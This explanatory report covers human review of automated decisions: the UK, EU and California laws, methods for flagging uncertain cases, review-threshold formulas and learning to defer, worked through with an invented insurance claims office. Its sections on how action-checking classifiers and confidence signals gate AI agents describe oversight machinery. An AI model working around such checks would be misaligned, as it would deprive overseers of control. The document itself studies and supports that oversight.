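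The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. When the law was still a bill, the Public Law Project objected that it removed people's right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data were involved.

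That exception could matter for the firefighters' claim, which includes information about a child's medicine. If a British insurer's decision on the claim counted as significant, the insurer could not leave it to software without explicit consent or one of a few narrow legal grounds. Automating only favourable decisions doesn't avoid the UK safeguards either, because the general rules cover favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. The separate rules for law enforcement cover only decisions with adverse effects.

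Under the ICO's draft guidance, a review is meaningful if a suitably trained person considers the relevant data and has the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. This has to happen for every decision, so spot checks don't count. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. A statutory code will follow, but probably not before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO said in October 2026 that it expects approval thresholds for AI agents to be proportionate to the risk, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

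The EU's AI Act will add requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it), and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the settlement of household insurance claims.

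Adding a human reviewer has different effects under the GDPR and the EU AI Act. If the reviewer really makes the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, because the decision isn't solely automated. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk even when a person formally makes the final decision, and the Act also regulates the quality of that person's oversight.

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, health insurers may use software to help approve treatment, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A newer California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's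 judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

California has also passed a law that, from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law does not define "primarily relies", according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*.

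The corroboration test also has a weakness, because the reviewer may check the output against the data that produced it instead of against independent evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or witness interviews. Rechecking the same data catches miscalculations better than it catches misleading data. A Robodebt officer who checked a debt only against the employer's annual figure could have confirmed the debt, because the annual figure was correct.

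### Green's case against oversight requirements

These laws rely on reviewers to catch a system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence does not support relying on reviewers in this way, partly because they tend to defer to the system.

He also argued that the requirement can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. This makes the algorithm easier to accept but no better, and if it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Canada's promise that only an officer can refuse a visa would be open to this criticism if, in practice, officers refused every application the software had not approved.

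A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) gives Green some support, since it reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. But this inconsistency does not show that review can't work, and scrapping the requirement would also remove protection where review does work.

A better response is to keep the requirement but tie it to evidence that the review works, and Green proposes something close to this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review this justification and evidence before the agency went ahead.

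The claims office could apply the same standard before it lets software draft refusals for reviewers to confirm. It could mix 100 refusals it knows are wrong into the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only 30, their approval would be weak protection, and the office should redesign the review or stop the software from drafting refusals. Reviewers may catch more errors than usual if they know they are being tested, and the trial can't show whether the policy behind the refusals is fair. It would still be a stricter test than the review rules described above, which cover the reviewer's authority, training and evidence but set no minimum for the share of wrong decisions that reviewers must catch.

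## Detecting the cases that need a person

Even if the invented claims office sends every refusal and fraud accusation to a person, it still has to catch other mistakes, such as a payment for the wrong amount. To do that, it needs a sign that the software may be deciding a claim wrongly. The sign can come from a fixed rule, the software's confidence, a comparison with past claims or other models, or a request for help. All of these miss some errors and flag some correct decisions, so the office has to count both.

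### Recall and precision

On a typical day, the office's software flags 1,200 of its 10,000 claims. It flags 160 of the 200 claims it would decide wrongly and lets the other 40 through.

| Invented office, one day | Decision wrong | Decision right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,040 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,760 | 8,800 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong decisions that the software flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged claims with wrong decisions, here 160 of 1,200, or about 13%. If the office picked 1,200 claims at random, it would find only about 24 wrong decisions, so flagging finds nearly seven times as many.

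A useless system can have excellent recall or excellent precision. Software that flags every claim has 100% recall, but its precision is only 2% and people have to review everything. If it flags only ten claims and all ten contain errors, its precision is 100%, but it misses the other 190 errors. The percentage of claims the software classifies correctly is an even worse measure, because software that never flagged anything would score 98%.

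The error rate among unflagged claims is only 0.45%, but this doesn't show what the errors cost. At the costs assumed earlier, 40 missed errors would cost $8,000 a day if they were all on typical claims and $80,000 if they were all on unusual ones. The office also can't work out its recall from reviewers' results alone, so it has to audit some unflagged claims to estimate how many errors got through.

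### Fixed rules and missing data

A fixed rule flags any claim that fails a set condition or lacks required data. Rules take little computation, and a reviewer can see at once why a claim was flagged. But they catch only the problems someone anticipated, and a false date passes the same checks as a true one. The firefighters' claim passes every completeness check because the form has no field for who cut off the power.

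A language model can also check a customer's letter for missing facts, but it may simply answer without them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this failure in 2025 with AbstentionBench. As *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes it, the test covers six kinds of unanswerable question, including questions that omit a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or have several possible readings. It also includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well by declining everything. According to *EARS* (2026), the test showed that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should decline. If a payment depends on a particular fact, a required field is safer than relying on a model to notice that it is missing.

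### Confidence scores and the confident error

A typical classifier gives each possible outcome a raw score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The usual formula, called softmax, is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_k$ is the score for outcome $k$ and $p_k$ is its share. The largest share serves as the confidence. If "pay as groceries" scores 5 and "reject" scores 1, the software has 98% confidence in paying.

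This works best when a case could fit more than one of the outcomes the software can recognize. For example, the two readings of the vet's smudged bill get similar scores, and the low confidence triggers a flag.

It works badly when a case is unfamiliar but looks ordinary. If the firefighters' claim arrives on a windy day and passes the weather check, it gets the same scores as a grocery claim, and the software pays it with 98% confidence. The formula doesn't measure whether the software has seen such a claim before, and the shares have to add up to 1 even when none of the outcomes fits.

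Changing the threshold would help little, because this claim is among those the software is most confident about. To catch it, the office would have to flag every claim with the same or lower confidence, which could include most of the ordinary storm claims. Better calibration may not help either. If the software is right about 98 of every 100 claims with this score, the score is already well calibrated, and the medicine claim is one of the two expected errors.

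*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that modern neural networks can be sharply overconfident, and that uncertainty estimates which look sound on familiar data can fail badly when the data change.

### Distance from past cases

Software can directly measure how closely a new claim resembles past ones. It turns each claim into a list of numbers, finds the most similar past claims and calculates their distance from the new one. The office might flag a claim if it is farther from its neighbours than 99% of past claims were from theirs. A simpler method counts similar past cases. Both methods can flag a claim that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

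The result depends on which details the numbers represent. If they cover only the amount, the region and the weather, the firefighters' claim falls in the middle of the storm claims. Adding the customer's note might make it stand out, but with enough details nearly every claim is unusual in some way. Distance also doesn't measure error, because the software may handle an unusual claim, such as one in a rare language, well.

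A change in the business can cause the opposite problem. If the insurer starts covering medicine in January, a new claim may closely resemble thousands of old ones that were decided under the old wording. The software's answer would then be out of date even though the distance is small.

### Disagreement between models or repeated runs

Another method is to have several models decide the same claim, or to run one model several times with some randomness, and flag the claim if the answers differ. When the answers are amounts, the software can flag the claim based on how widely they vary. Models tend to disagree where past data don't clearly support one answer, because slight differences in training then lead to different results. Each extra run adds to the computing cost.

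Comparing several models' answers can miss an error when the models make the same mistake. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave agents built on six companies' models 41 questions about synthetic finance and insurance documents, with the relevant files buried among irrelevant ones. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were answered wrongly by at least four of the six. This fell to 14% under a provisional rescoring that accepted some correct answers the original grader had rejected. The models' errors overlapped under both scorings, but the extent is unclear. Comparing repeated runs of one model probably catches fewer errors than comparing different models, since every run has the same gaps in what the model learned.

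### When ranking by confidence improves results

An office that has people handle its least certain cases expects the remaining automated decisions to be more accurate. Doku sets out when this is true. If $c(X)$ is the confidence in a case and $acc(X)$ is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, then the accuracy of the cases that meet a minimum confidence $t$ is

$$SA(t) = E[acc(X) \mid c(X) \ge t]$$

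Doku's theorem is that this accuracy never falls as $t$ rises if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". For any two confidence levels $a < b$, the cases between them must be no more accurate on average than the cases above them:

$$E[acc(X) \mid a \le c(X) < b] \le E[acc(X) \mid c(X) \ge b]$$

The conditions, which Doku calls straightforward, follow from how averages work. Removing a group of cases lowers the average only if that group was better than the rest. Suppose the invented office has 1,000 claims with confidence between 90% and 95%, of which 990 are right, and 4,000 with higher confidence, of which 3,880 are right. The lower group is 99% accurate and the upper one 97%. If the office raises its minimum from 90% to 95%, the accuracy of its automated decisions falls from 97.4% to 97%, and reviewers get another 1,000 claims.

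A stricter condition, rank alignment, requires that a case with higher confidence never has lower expected accuracy. This rules out inversion zones. An office can test for rank alignment with a rank correlation, and for inversions by sorting past cases into confidence bands and comparing accuracy across the bands. Both tests should use cases that played no part in building the system. They measure overall patterns, so a confidence score can pass both while a rare case like the firefighters' claim still gets 98% confidence.

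Doku argues that whether the conditions hold depends on the source of the uncertainty. He calls it structural when the system has too little data, as with a new customer, and contextual when something has changed or the data leave out something important. He tested this distinction on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings, with a model that predicts how many stars a person will give a film. In one test the model had no earlier ratings from the people involved, and its confidence depended on how many ratings each film had. In another it learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, with confidence based on how many ratings the person had given and the film had received. A third method based confidence on the disagreement between five versions of the model. Doku removed the least certain predictions in steps and measured the root mean square error of the rest, in stars.

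| Share of predictions removed | New people, counts | Later ratings, counts | Later ratings, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new people, the error fell at every step. For later ratings, using counts to choose which predictions to remove reduced the error only until a tenth were gone. The error then rose, and at 25% it was higher than with random removal. The number of old ratings doesn't show whose taste has since changed. Disagreement worked better, with only a tiny rise in error at 20%. Re-estimating the cut-offs from recent ratings did not help, because the ranking itself was wrong.

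The conditions held on Doku's other datasets. In one test, a model sorted 10,000 hospital encounters from MIMIC-IV into 12 care pathways. It was right in 35% of cases overall, but its accuracy was 93% on the 3% of cases it was most confident about. Ranking cases by confidence can therefore work correctly and still leave people to handle nearly all of them.

The other three datasets, RetailRocket, Criteo and Yoochoose, come from online shopping and advertising. Visitors in higher confidence tiers bought more often, but this is weaker evidence for exception routing because it shows who buys rather than which decisions are right. But on Criteo, with hand-chosen weights, visitors in the lowest tier bought more often than those in the middle tier (9.3% against 6.9%). This inversion disappeared when Doku had a model learn the weights from data.

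A second model can be trained to recognise exceptions, but it may do worse on new data. Doku trained one on the MovieLens ratings, defining exceptions as the largest 5% of the errors in the training data. Given one exception and one ordinary case, the classifier gave the exception the higher score about 71% of the time on the training data but only 61–62% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. He concludes that such labels are unreliable when conditions change. But a model trained to predict large errors also reduced the error on later ratings from 1.027 to 1.016 and did better than counts, so his results are less discouraging than his conclusion.

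Most of the evidence that confidence fails under changing conditions comes from this one film dataset, where the differences are about a hundredth of a star. The theorem is most useful as a test an office can run on its own decisions.

### A language model's stated uncertainty

Developers often can't see the probabilities inside a commercial language model, but they can ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing. But the model generates the rating as text, just as it generates the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

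*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released up to mid-2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death and estimated the chance of being within a given number of years. In the hardest version, within one year, their estimates averaged 34% when the true chance was 9.6%. This is a problem for exception routing because stated confidence falls too little on the hard cases, where the office most needs a warning. Across all versions of that test, the five models marketed as reasoning models were close to calibrated, while the six chat models estimated about 67% when the true chance was 53%.

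ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were unknowable without being there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result:

$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it does not measure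 calibration alone.

Sánchez's questions are closer to office work. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for every one of its 123 answers, and 98.5 on average, but was right 83% of the time. When nearly every answer gets the same number, a threshold can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. When it stated 90 or more, it was right about 95% of the time, though that fell to 89% when irrelevant files surrounded the evidence. The exact gaps are uncertain because Sánchez works alone at a company, the set of questions is small, and the grader rejected some correct answers.

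A model can also decline to answer. According to *Twin Worlds* (2026), it is difficult to get models to do this partly because training aims at high benchmark scores instead of recognising limits. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark changes that incentive by rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring refusals as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. In the benchmark's paper, only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports results in which Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 and four of 40 models scored above zero. The best score had risen to 33 by April 2026 and to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, by September.

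The latest version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), uses harder questions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it didn't get right and declined or partly answered the rest. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. The benchmark tests remembered facts, whereas claims software can read the policy and the customer's documents.

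Reasoning may make models worse at declining to answer but better at stating their confidence. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that on AbstentionBench, training models to reason made them worse at declining. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was better at standard and high reasoning effort than at low effort. An office that relies on both a model's stated confidence and its refusals therefore has to test both.

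*PhantomBench* also finds that a model's behaviour on concepts that don't exist is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones. The claims office could therefore test how the software handles rare cases by submitting claims that cite invented policy clauses and counting how often it flags those clauses.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that works through a task in steps can ask a question instead of taking the next step. The model that chooses the actions can also choose to ask, so no separate formula has to trigger the question, and developers can train the model to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

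Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of stops. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and seek approval (11%). Many of these stops concern the user's preferences or permissions, so they don't necessarily mean the agent was about to make a mistake.

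Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. More experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns. Full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In at least some of those cases, the agent had presumably continued when it should have asked.

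These figures count stops and interruptions, not errors, so they can't be used to calculate recall or precision. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The evidence also comes from one company's product and mostly from programming, where people can often test the result. In a claims office, there may be nobody watching while the agent works.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a separate classifier check an agent's actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. The company says that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once, and that some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures can't be used to calculate how much interruptions fell, because one counts chats and the other counts actions.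 They also don't measure how many harmful actions got through.

### A request from the person affected

The customer may know that something is wrong when the software hasn't flagged it. The office can include a button with every decision so the customer can request review by a person, or it can treat certain phone calls and letters as requests for review. This doesn't require estimating a probability, and it can bring in facts that aren't recorded in any field.

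Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, explain mathematically why such facts matter. The best routing rule sends a case to a person when the person is more likely than the system to be right. To apply it, the routing software has to identify where each does better, and they show that it can't fully do this when the person relies on information the system can't observe. They study people who make the decisions, but the same gap exists when a customer knows that firefighters cut off the power. If the form included a question about whether anything else had happened, her answer could give the software that fact before it decides.

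This signal works only if people realise that a decision is wrong and have the time and confidence to object. Most people contacted in the Robodebt pilots did not respond. The signal is also more likely to reveal underpayments than overpayments, because customers who receive too much have little reason to complain.

### Combining the signals

The office can flag a claim when any one signal fires, which raises recall but adds false alarms. It should judge each signal by the errors that no other signal finds. Suppose 200 of its 1,200 flags come only from the distance measure, and ten of those claims are wrong, a precision of 5% compared with 13% overall. Dropping the distance measure would raise overall precision to 15% and save 200 reviews, but it would lower recall from 80% to 75%. The ten missed errors would be on claims unlike any the office had seen before, which the software had settled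 with confidence.

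## Setting the threshold and choosing who decides

At the invented claims office, the distance measure flags 200 claims that nothing else flags, and ten of them are wrong. Whether people should read all 200 to find those ten depends on what an error costs, what a review costs and how often reviewers get the answer right. A short formula combines these into a threshold for any outcome the office is willing to automate.

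### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that the software is wrong about a claim and *L* the loss from an error, including whatever the customer loses. If nobody reviews the claim, the expected loss is *pL*.

A review costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's time and the claimant's wait. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of wrong decisions, so a loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L* remains. But reviewers also make mistakes of their own. They spoil a share *f* of right decisions, which adds (1 − *p*)*fL* if a spoiled decision costs as much as any other error. Review pays when all this comes to less than the loss without it:

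$$c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fL < pL$$

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

$$c + fL < p(d+f)L$$

and dividing both sides by (*d* + *f*)*L* gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{f + c/L}{d + f}$$

A perfect reviewer corrects every wrong decision and leaves every right one unchanged, so *d* is 1, *f* is 0 and the threshold becomes *c*/*L*. This has the same form as the classic reject rule, under which a system should decline to answer when its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the optimal version of that rule to Chow.

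Suppose that a review in the invented office costs $20, and that reviewers correct 75% of wrong decisions but change 2% of right ones to wrong. The table compares these reviewers with perfect ones, and with weak ones who correct only 30% of wrong decisions.

| Loss from an error (invented) | Threshold, perfect reviewer | Threshold, corrects 75% and spoils 2% | Threshold, corrects 30% and spoils 2% |
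|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| $2,000 | 1% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 6.6% |

A single threshold for the whole office would therefore be wrong for most of its claims. The 200 claims that only the distance measure flagged each have a 5% chance of error, which is above the threshold if an error costs $2,000 and well below it if an error costs $200. At $2,000 per error, the office would lose $20,000 a day if it didn't review these claims. Reviewing them would cost $4,000, leave $5,000 of errors uncorrected and add $7,600 of new ones, so the office would save $3,400 a day. At $200 per error, the same reviews would leave the office $3,260 a day worse off.

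Perfect reviewers would have saved $16,000 on the $2,000 claims. Much of the difference comes from spoiled decisions, because 190 of the 200 claims were decided correctly before review and a reviewer could spoil any of them. Reducing the share of correct decisions that reviewers spoil from 2% to 1% would save the office almost as much as raising the share of errors they correct from 75% to 95%.

Reviewers' mistakes also change the threshold most when the stakes are highest. They raise it by about half when $200 is at stake and nearly quadruple it at $2,000. As the potential loss grows, the cost of the review stops mattering, but the reviewer is still just as likely to spoil a right decision. With these reviewers, the threshold therefore can't fall below *f*/(*d* + *f*), or 2.6%, however much money is at stake. If the software has only a 1% chance of being wrong about a $20,000 claim, an ordinary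 review does more harm than good. The office could still give such a claim to someone who spoils fewer right decisions.

Some claims are too small to be worth reviewing. With *d* at 75%, a $20 review costs more than it saves on average if an error would cost less than about $27, even when the software is certainly wrong.

The formula oddly implies that weaker reviewers should get fewer claims. The arithmetic is correct, but a higher threshold lets more errors through, so an office whose reviewers catch only 30% of errors should probably improve the review before raising the threshold.

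Nor does a spoiled decision always cost as much as the error that review was meant to catch. If it costs a different amount, *M*, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c + fM}{dL + fM}$$

If each software error costs $2,000 and each reviewer error only $200, the threshold falls from 3.9% to 1.6%. The costs might differ this way if reviewers tend to overpay slightly while the software leaves families without medicine.

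### Where the numbers come from

An office can usually estimate the cost of a review from its own records, but the reviewers' error rates are harder to estimate. To measure *d*, it has to know which decisions were wrong before the reviewer saw them, and to measure *f*, it has to check overrides of decisions that were right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out a similar calculation for software that reads financial documents, including a term for the loss that remains after review because the reviewer erred or could not resolve the case. It recommends reporting how often reviewers accept the machine's errors, how often they change correct output, how long reviews take, and how often reviewers agree with each other. The paper is theoretical and reports no measurements of these.

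The formula also depends on well-calibrated error estimates. If the software gives $2,000 claims a 3% chance of error when the true figure is 15%, they fall below the 3.9% threshold and skip review, even though reviewing them would have saved an average of $171 each.

Treating *d* and *f* as constants also assumes that reviewers perform equally well wherever the threshold is set. They may do worse on harder cases, and changing the threshold changes which cases they see, which may affect how well they judge them. The office would have to measure both rates again after any large change.

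### Risk and coverage

An organisation that cannot estimate the financial cost of its errors can choose an acceptable error rate instead. A risk–coverage curve shows what share of cases the system could settle alone at that rate. To draw the curve, the organisation takes past cases with known outcomes and moves the threshold across its full range. At each step it records the share of cases the system would settle alone (coverage) and the error rate among those cases (selective risk).

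In the invented office, the earlier figures give two points on the curve. The risk is 2% at full coverage and 0.45% at 88% coverage, when the software flags 1,200 claims. Flagging 1,200 claims at random would have left the risk at 2%. With a good confidence score, the curve drops steeply as soon as the software flags the least certain cases. If the curve rises anywhere as coverage falls, the score has ranked some good decisions below worse ones, as happened with Doku's film ratings.

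The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. But a system that rarely errs will have a small area even if its confidence is nearly useless, so Chatrath and colleagues also report how well confidence ranks the answers. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the 16 systems they tested, ranking ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

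### Two systems with the same accuracy

A risk–coverage curve covers only the decisions that nobody reviews. READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, is a procedure that adds the people. Most of the researchers behind it work at Scale AI. If γ is coverage, *a* the accuracy of the cases the system settles alone and *a*ₕ the share of reviewed cases that come out right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

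$$R = \gamma a + (1-\gamma)a_h$$

The organisation sets a target for *R*, and the procedure looks for the threshold that meets it with the least review.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical audits. In each, an agent received a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the evidence, apply the medical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell", with a stated confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its reliability reached the 76% target.

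| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Share reviewed | Estimated reliability | Reviewer success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
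| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but to meet the target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. In an office with 10,000 cases a day, GPT-5.4 would require 960 more reviews a day. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, so a less strict threshold was enough.

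Qwen and MiniMax were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better, but Qwen needed far more review. Its stated confidence took only certain values, so the nearest threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only threshold that met the target sent everything to a person. Because of these gaps between thresholds, the researchers consider a comparison across many targets fairer than a comparison at 76% alone.

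GLM-5.2's result shows why the test on fresh cases matters. Its estimated reliability was just above the target, but the confidence range extended down to 72.5%. The researchers had aimed five points above the target when choosing thresholds, to guard against ones that look good only on the cases used to choose them. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

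The main weakness is that no clinician reviewed the flagged audits. The researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, whichever system had flagged them. The last column of the table gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still have qualified with the same threshold. At a 75% success rate, Sonnet 5 would have qualified but GPT-5.4 would not. Under the 90% assumption, no arrangement could be more than 90% reliable, and every system needed people to review over 90% of cases by the time the target reached 85%.

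Assuming a constant success rate for reviewers probably overstates the performance of the systems that are best at picking out their errors. A better confidence signal sends reviewers a higher share of wrong decisions, so their success rate would fall even if their skill stayed the same. With the claims office's invented rates, for example, reviewers would be right on 93.4% of a batch in which a fifth of the decisions were wrong, but on only 86.5% if half were wrong. The result for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 may still hold, but the real gap could be smaller.

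READY's basic target also counts every error equally. A claims office could therefore get thousands of small claims right, pay large ones wrongly, and still meet the target. The procedure allows an additional limit on severe losses, which an office with a wide range of claims would need.

### Learning to defer

Both the formula and READY's thresholds treat reviewers as equally good at every kind of case. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of being wrong about each of two $2,000 claims. One involves a smudged figure on a vet's bill, which the office's reviewers would misread 1% of the time. The other involves the value of an antique, which they would get wrong 12% of the time. A threshold of 3.9% sends both claims to a person, even though reviewers are more likely than the software to be wrong about the second.

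Learning to defer means training a system to choose, case by case, between deciding itself and passing the case to a person. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, describe the usual set-up. In its simplest form a wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each deferral costs a further δ. If *q* is the person's chance of error on the case, the system should defer when

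$$p > q + \delta$$

Dividing the $20 cost of a review by a $2,000 loss gives a δ of 0.01, so the vet's bill goes to a person and the antique does not. The office's threshold formula is a special case of this rule. When a reviewer checks the software's decision, the remaining chance of error is *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. Substituting that for *q* and *c*/*L* for δ gives the same threshold as before.

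Pugnana and colleagues note that much of the research literature sets δ to zero, which leaves the reviewers' time out of the calculation. An office with a limited number of reviewers may have to fix the share of cases they can take. The best policy is then to rank cases by how much a person would reduce the expected loss and send reviewers the highest-ranked cases, up to that share.

Raghu and colleagues framed the choice between algorithm and person as triage, in which a hospital estimates where an algorithm and its doctors are each likely to err and uses the doctors' time where it helps most. Madras and colleagues trained the prediction and the choice to defer together. They used a smoother measure of loss than an error count, which is hard to train on because most small adjustments to the system leave it unchanged and others change it suddenly. Training uses the system's loss when the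 system decides and the person's loss when it defers. Mozannar and Sontag developed a smooth measure and proved that minimising it, given enough data, leads to the best deferral rule.

To learn where people go wrong, all of these methods need many past cases with the system's decision, a reviewer's decision and the right answer. A claims office normally has reviewers' decisions only on flagged claims, so it can't tell how they would have done on the rest unless it sends them some. The records also go out of date when reviewers leave or when the information they get with each case changes. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the more expertise a person has, the more finely the routing system has to distinguish cases to identify where that expertise helps.

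Even the best rule for choosing whether the system or the person decides can give poor results when each lacks information the other has. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task in which two facts together determine which of four answers is correct. The system has one fact and the person has the other, so each can only narrow the answer to two possibilities and is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better than 50%, but anyone with both facts would always be right. In the claims office, the software might have the cause of the power cut while the clerk has only the receipt that distinguishes medicine from groceries. In their alternative, learning to ask, the person supplies a missing fact to a second model, which then decides. In their experiments, this outperformed learning to defer when people gave richer information than a bare answer. An office can get some of the same benefit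 by sending the reviewer the software's facts along with the flag.

### Deferring with or without the AI's advice

When a case goes to a person, the office must also decide whether to show them the system's answer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a routing system that makes this choice too. For each possible finding on a chest X-ray, the system could accept the AI's answer, defer to a radiologist who had not seen that answer, or defer to one who had.

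They used a public set of 324 X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, with and without AI assistance, and tested the method on 14 findings such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. They trained only the routing system and did not change the AI that read the X-rays. They averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data.

| Who decides | Accuracy on the 324 X-rays |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
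| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
| Best router with two choices (AI or unguided radiologists) | 92.0% |
| Best router with three choices | 97.5% |

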